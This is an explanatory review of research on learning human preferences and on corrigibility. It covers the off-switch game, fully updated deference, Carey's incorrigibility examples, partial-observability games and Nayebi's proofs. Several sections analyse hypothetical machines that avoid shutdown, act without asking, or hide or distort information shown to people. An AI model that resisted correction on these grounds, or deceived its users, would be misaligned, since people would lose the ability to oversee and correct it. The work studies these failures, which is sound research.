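A doctor who over-treats after a lawsuit doesn't meet the condition. If their real threshold is 0.10 but they treat most patients above 0.05, their usual decision is wrong for every patient between those two numbers. The machine will infer that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 9 times.

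The standard models tolerate much less error in the discount factor, which sets how much the person cares about later rewards. Suppose a purchase brings 1,000 units of pleasure now and has an unknown cost c next month. The person multiplies next month's cost by 0.9, and their choices show that the purchase is worth −1 to them, so the true c is about 1,112. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.91 solves 1,000 − 0.91c = −1 and gets c = 1,100. If it keeps using 0.91, its two errors cancel and it declines the purchase, as the person would. But if it plans with the correct factor of 0.9, it values the purchase at 1,000 − 990 = +10 and buys it.

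Large enough amounts will produce this reversal however close the two discount factors are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. It proves that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. This is a practical problem because estimates of how much people discount vary widely, and many behavioural studies suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate.

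The same theorem holds for mistakes about what will happen after each action. In the doctor's case, these are mistakes in the program's probabilities. If every probability is twice the doctor's own, a doctor who treats above 10 per cent appears to treat above 20 per cent, so a miss seems only four times as bad as a false alarm. In this example the damage is proportional to the mistake, and probabilities 1 per cent too high would hardly matter. The theorem, however, is about the worst case among all reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't among them.

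Another of their theorems shows that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead a machine to infer almost the opposite of the true reward. This is less alarming than it seems because, as Skalse and Abate point out, the proof relies on people who hardly care either way. Someone with a faint preference for tea might choose it 50.1 per cent of the time, and someone with a faint preference for coffee might choose tea 49.9 per cent of the time. A machine could easily confuse the two, but neither person would lose much.

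### Expecting a teacher who isn't teaching

People may or may not be trying to teach the machine, and it can guess wrong in either direction. Let H₀ be a literal person, who just does the task, and H₁ a pedagogic one. R₀ is a literal robot, which expects H₀, and R₁ is a pragmatic robot, which expects H₁. If U is the score that a pair earns, Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

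R₁ is the best response to H₁, the teacher, so it does at least as well with H₁ as R₀ does. H₁ teaches in a way that helps R₀, so R₀ does at least as well with H₁ as with H₀. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with H₀. The teacher doesn't have to be perfect, since the proof requires only that teaching doesn't lower the score with R₀.

The kitchen simulations by Malik and colleagues don't quite fit this ranking, because the robot that expected teaching did slightly better than the standard IRL robot even when the human didn't teach. The difference may be due to chance, or the IRL robot's policy may not have been a true best response.

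In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts at 50 per cent and sees the person stay on the pavement, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third for a robot that assumes the person is literal, and to zero for a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching. If the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot has ruled out something that is true one time in three, and because it is certain, it has no reason to ask.

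Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the routes that people took in the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. The robots had to work out which colours were safe, from eight possible combinations. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

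Real teachers evidently don't behave quite as the teaching model predicts. It fit only 70.0 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task. In simulations where teachers followed the teaching model 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

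A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better, but its guesses about the tiles didn't improve. They explain how this can happen with a small example, in which three people want A and six want B:

| | Took action 1 | Took action 2 | Took action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
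| Want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In a model that matches these frequencies exactly, both groups take action 2 a third of the time, so a robot that starts with equal probabilities for A and B keeps them equal after seeing action 2. A worse model, in which people who want B take action 2 two thirds of the time, makes the data four times less likely. But a robot using it gives B a probability of two thirds after action 2, which is the correct share among people who take that action. B is actually twice as common as A, so the model's error offsets the error in the robot's prior, and correcting only one can make the inference worse.

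Pragmatic robots give people extra control, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also point out in their reply that literal robots are prone to overconfidence.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Assistance games assume that the person knows θ, but people often have to try something before they know whether they like it. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) gives the example of someone who likes either tea or coffee but doesn't yet know which. The person gets a reward of 1 from the right drink and 0 from the wrong one, and loses 0.1 if they make it themselves. Each morning, a robot can make one of the drinks before the person wakes up or leave the choice to them.

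| Robot's plan | Average daily reward in the long run |
|---|---|
| Watch the person's first choice, then make that drink every day | 0.5 |
| Never make a drink | 0.9 |
| Make a drink on day one, watch the person choose on day two, then make that drink every day | 1.0 |

Copying the first choice would be the best plan if the person knew what they liked. Here, it repeats a random guess forever.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, extend this to any number of options, each with an unknown average reward. (A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines that pay out at different rates.) Every round has three steps:

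1. The person suggests an option, based on the rewards so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and picks either that option or another one.
3. The person sees the reward, but the robot doesn't.

Helping is easy if the person already knows the best option and makes only random mistakes. The robot can pick whatever the person has suggested most often, and its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the two play. If the person suggests the better of two drinks 60 per cent of the time, and the other drink is worth 0.5 less, the limit is about 25.

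The same robot can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose they always suggest whatever has done best so far. If a good option happens to disappoint at first, they may never suggest it again, and a robot that follows their suggestions will never give them another chance to try it.

A robot can avoid this by exploring on the person's behalf. It tries every option on a fixed schedule, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise picks the one the person has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's average regret goes to zero as long as the person suggests the option with the best average to date more often than any other. The theorem doesn't bound how quickly the regret shrinks, and the person has to accept sometimes getting things they didn't ask for.

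People who do better alone aren't necessarily easier to help. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and the person repeats an option after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. This strategy, *win-stay-lose-shift*, is poor for someone acting alone, because they abandon even the best option whenever it gives a 0. But the robot can infer each reward from whether the person stays or switches, so it can do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across the strategies tested, the more a person's first five suggestions revealed about the best option, the lower the pair's regret tended to be (a correlation of −0.82).

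The robot's assumptions made a big difference. These are the changes in total reward compared with no help:

| Simulated person's strategy | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
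| Upper credible limit (favours options that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Even with the right model, the robot slightly reduced the near-optimal person's reward, although it could have avoided this by following every suggestion. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the approximate training method. A robot that assumed the wrong kind of learning could also do harm, though usually less than one that assumed the person did not learn at all. An exception was the robot trained to help the near-optimal person, which reduced the reward of five of the six kinds of people tested.

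In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan considers the main result to be the failure of robots that ignore learning, and calls the win-stay-lose-shift result "pretty obvious". Chan worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and says a small application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. It also isn't clear how to build the idea into practical algorithms. One follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), considers people who avoid risk and lets the robot see what kind of reward each option gives, so it has to learn only how the person values each kind.

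### Confidently wrong after three patients

Overestimating someone's rationality is harmless with unlimited data, but it can do serious harm when the program has seen only a few decisions. The doctor in the first example has a θ of 0.1 and a β of 5. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to θ being 0.1 or 0.5, and every patient has a 30 per cent chance of a heart attack. The doctor should treat all of them but sends 27 per cent home.

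Each decision multiplies the odds between the two thresholds by exp(0.2β), using whatever β the program assumes. This factor is about 2.7 for β = 5 and about 22,000 for β = 50. Suppose the doctor sends home two of the first three patients. The one correct decision cancels out one of the mistakes, so the program's belief is the same as after a single mistake:

| β that the program assumes | Probability it gives to the wrong threshold, 0.5 |
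|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 73% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 50 | 99.995% |

A doctor like this makes at least two mistakes in three decisions about 18 per cent of the time, so this result isn't unusual. The program with the correct β would now advise treating anyone above 39 per cent, while the one that assumes β = 50 would advise treatment only above 50 per cent. The second program would send a patient at 45 per cent home, even though this doctor considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. It would also assign little value to asking about another patient or letting the doctor overrule it, because it is overconfident.

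Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated people who were still learning what they liked. They gave a machine five of a person's choices and had it assume the person already knew. For three of the five learning strategies the simulated people used, the machine's estimate of the rewards was then worse than before it received any choices.

More decisions would correct the program's mistake about β. The chance that most of the doctor's decisions are wrong falls to about 5 per cent after 11 patients and 1 per cent after 21. But more decisions wouldn't correct a consistent bias. Suppose the doctor's real threshold is 0.5, but fear of lawsuits makes them act like someone with a threshold of 0.1. After 20 patients, even a program with the correct β would typically assign a probability of about 99.99 per cent to a threshold of 0.1, and that probability would tend to rise with every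 further patient.

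## Does uncertainty about human preferences make a machine accept correction?

A machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, as long as it expects the person to judge better than it would. This reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the machine is confident about the wrong thing. If the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, even a machine with exactly the right goal will sometimes act without asking or hide information. The most ambitious recent proof relies on rewarding the machine directly for waiting instead of on its uncertainty.

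### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stay switched on because, as Russell likes to say, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. In their small assistance game, the machine is considering an action, such as booking a flight, that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the machine has only a belief about it. The machine has three options:

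- It can book the flight without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the flight and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the flight if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, the values of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better than both if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

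Suppose the machine believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Booking immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the good flights and stops the bad ones.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is less than 2 once e is above 0.4. The limit depends on how confident the machine is:

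| Machine's probability that the flight is good | Value of booking now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

With equal stakes on both sides, a machine that leans towards booking waits only if it expects to be wrong more often than the person. This is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

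They also derive a formula for a person whose errors follow the Boltzmann model. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction),

where s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if people overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because they don't.

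A machine must therefore be uncertain about human preferences to accept correction from a person who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves this for its own version of the problem. But uncertainty isn't enough, because the machine that is 60 per cent confident still won't wait for someone who is wrong half the time.

Asking must also carry no penalty, a point that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022). When the machine is 99 per cent confident, waiting for even a perfect judge gains only 0.1, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption loses more than that.

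A designer could make the machine less confident than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a simulation where the machine gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The extra doubt made the machine more likely to wait but less useful, because it got worse at working out what to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

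Suppose only 60 per cent of flights are good, but a faulty prior makes the machine certain that all of them are. The person errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that booking is worth 10 and waiting for the person is worth 9, so it books without giving the person a chance to use the off switch. Booking is actually worth 2 and waiting 5, so the off switch fails to prevent the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent.

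*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or follow a risky plan worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The person knows θ, and both values are equally likely. In 10 per cent of machines, a programmer has flipped a sign, so the plan appears to be worth 2 or 54. A faulty machine prefers the plan for either value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. The sign is wrong and θ is 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they do. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

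Carey then tries several repairs:

- If engineers hard-wire the machine to obey the shutdown command, the person can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and switching off any machine that does something else. But if a faulty machine can find a route on which nobody gets the chance to press the button, it takes that route.
- If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, it will do so even when it is working properly.
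- If the reward for shutting down equals what the machine would otherwise expect to earn, the result depends on trivial details. The machine leaves the switch alone if avoiding it costs slightly more than it gains, but avoids it if, say, the switch's hardware would be slightly useful for something else.

The best defense of the original theorem is that it assumes a sound prior, so designers should choose one broad enough to allow for their own mistakes. Carey answers that no computer can reason over every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which could contain an error.

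Testing the machine's model against the person's behaviour doesn't fully solve this either. Carey considers a machine that obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if it has predicted the person's commands badly. If a bug makes it treat "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, its predictions will look perfect. It will then stop obeying, and may carry on when the person wants it to shut down.

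Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. This seems sensible, but the machine must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey and Everitt (2023) reported in *Human Control* that no algorithm yet gave machines an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

### When the machine has learned enough

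In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U that way, and then decide for itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed this into an objection called *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine assigns equal probability to red and blue, and values the right colour at 100 and the wrong one at 0. If people switch it off, they will use the materials for other things, many of them in their favourite colour, an outcome the machine values at 60.

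| Machine's option | Value by its own measure |
|---|---|
| Guess a colour and start now | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Avoid the switch, find out the colour, then start | 100 |

The machine resists being switched off only because it has the last option. It resists even before it learns the colour, because it can foresee learning it. The people in this story don't want the world filled with paperclips at all, but the machine's hypotheses don't include that possibility, so it can't learn this from any amount of evidence about colours.

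Making the machine believe that it can't learn from people's behaviour wouldn't help. Pressing the off switch is also behaviour, so the machine would have no reason to take notice of it.

Russell replied that the machine would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper. It starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, so corrections matter along the way. He also argued that a rule for learning preferences is much easier to get right than a list of the preferences, just as it is easier to write an algorithm for square roots than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule is probably much simpler. But he said that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the machine has no more reason to accept shutdown than one that had those values from the start.

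Both arguments seem right under their own assumptions. If the prior includes what people really want and the machine learns correctly, it is fairly harmless for the machine to stop deferring. When it knows a flight is good, waiting for a person who errs 10 per cent of the time loses both of them a point on average. If the prior leaves out what people really want, the machine seems cooperative at first and then becomes confidently wrong, as in Carey's example. An observer would struggle to tell these two machines apart, since both are certain and both refuse to stop.

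The machine can also stop waiting for the person before it has finished learning. In the flight example, a machine that is 95 per cent sure stops waiting for a person who errs more than 5 per cent of the time.

### When each side knows something different

So far, the person has known everything relevant about the action. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption, but keep a rational person, a shared reward, free questions and a single round. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. These are the values of running it:

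| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so the person allows it only with version 2.0. The average result is 1.

The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The person can then infer that any request is about modern code, and lets the code run only if the version is 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75. The assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the person's goal and the person is perfectly rational.

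If the assistant can say which code it has, the person can make the right decision in all four cases, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has seen or if its observations add nothing to the person's. Conversely, if the person can tell the assistant everything they have seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never defers.

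Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks, but if the person can see the whole version number, it asks about only one of the two kinds of code. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the person gets to decide half as often. Garber and colleagues also construct games with a limited channel for messages, in which allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

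Acting without asking is harmless in these games if the payoffs include everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues caution that they may not. For example, someone might want the final say over which files are deleted, and the payoff table assigns no value to that.

### When a good assistant hides things

Emmons and colleagues study whether an assistant with the right goal would ever limit what the person sees. In one of their examples, the assistant tries to install some software, succeeds half the time, and can turn on a log that shows the result. Running an experiment is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't, while skipping it is worth 0. Without the log, the person's best choice is to skip the experiment. With the log, they run it only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns on the log and reveals its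 failures, whereas the RLHF assistant in the similar example by Lang and colleagues learned to hide them.

Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an assistant to hide something. One is to pass on information that only the assistant has. Suppose a person sees two available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which one is compatible with their computer. If the person chooses at random, they succeed half the time. If the assistant hides the incompatible version, they always succeed. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide anything for this reason if it has no private information or can freely tell the person what it knows.

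They also show that hiding an item can be informative as part of a policy. If the person knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. In this sense, there is always an optimal joint policy that withholds nothing useful. But a person who doesn't know the policy can't correct the assistant if it has hidden the wrong version. A full list with a recommendation would be just as helpful and much easier to check.

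Another reason for an assistant to distort what a person sees is to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both computers use ordinary processors, so the assistant can learn only the brand preference from the choice. If it makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it learns the preference that matters for later jobs. This is harmless within the model because the later benefit outweighs the small loss now, but most people would call it deception in real life. The incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences and the assistant can tell the person what it knows.

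The third reason is human error. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the difference in value is small. With β = 1, the average value of their choice is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant hides the manual. For a much more erratic person with β = 0.1, the manual is better (2.60 compared with 2.39) because it helps them take more care when the stakes are high. An assistant that assumes the wrong β could easily hide the more useful document.

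In simulations where a person picks one of five products, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant had more reason to hide products when it had more private information. If the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for them. The assistant would do the same to a competent person if it mistakenly thought they were choosing at random.

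### Rewarding the machine for waiting

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach, in which the machine waits however confident it is. Its score is a weighted sum of five terms, from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off
2. a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works
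3. +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise
4. a penalty for side effects that change what it could achieve on a range of other goals
5. the ordinary reward for the task, which must lie between −B and B.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, a machine that maximises this score exactly will always wait if it can, provided the weights are far enough apart. In the flight example, B is 10, and weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions if any irreversible step incurs the full side-effect penalty of 1. Even if the person always makes the wrong choice, the first and last terms add up to 43 − 4 = 39 for waiting and −43 + 2 = −41 for booking immediately.

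The proof therefore needs no assumption about the person's rationality or the machine's prior over U. But this is because the machine is rewarded directly for the behaviour the proof is meant to guarantee, and the self-driving car would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi acknowledges that a machine can be correctable without being beneficial. He adds two assumptions to show that the person is no worse off on average. The person must switch the machine off whenever its action has a worse expected outcome than stopping, given what they know. Switching it off at the start must also do no harm on average, which might not hold for a machine that runs a ventilator.

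A second theorem covers machines that learn the five terms imperfectly. It limits the probability of acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step to

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is about 2.3, so keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires a combined error below about 0.004, on a scale where scores can exceed 100. Wider gaps would allow more error. The abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorem uses the largest error in any situation. A network that is almost always accurate but badly wrong in one rare case doesn't qualify, and this is the kind of fault that Carey was worried about.

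The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it sounds. The theorem requires the gaps between the weights to be large compared with everything the machine could gain later. Even with the best possible weights, the discount factor γ must therefore be below 1/11, so a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. The theorem also covers gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a safety failure, it guarantees only that the probability of this loss exceeding 0.5 is at most 98.8 per cent.

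The guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds covers almost no cases. It applies only if the machine's expected task reward in every safe situation is at least B, the highest reward possible. When the expected reward equals B, the formula allows no error.

Nayebi also considers what happens if someone tampers with the machine and replaces its values. He proves that no program can determine, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever resist correction. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop, and that problem is known to be unsolvable. He argues that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a machine that passes this check could still resist correction later.
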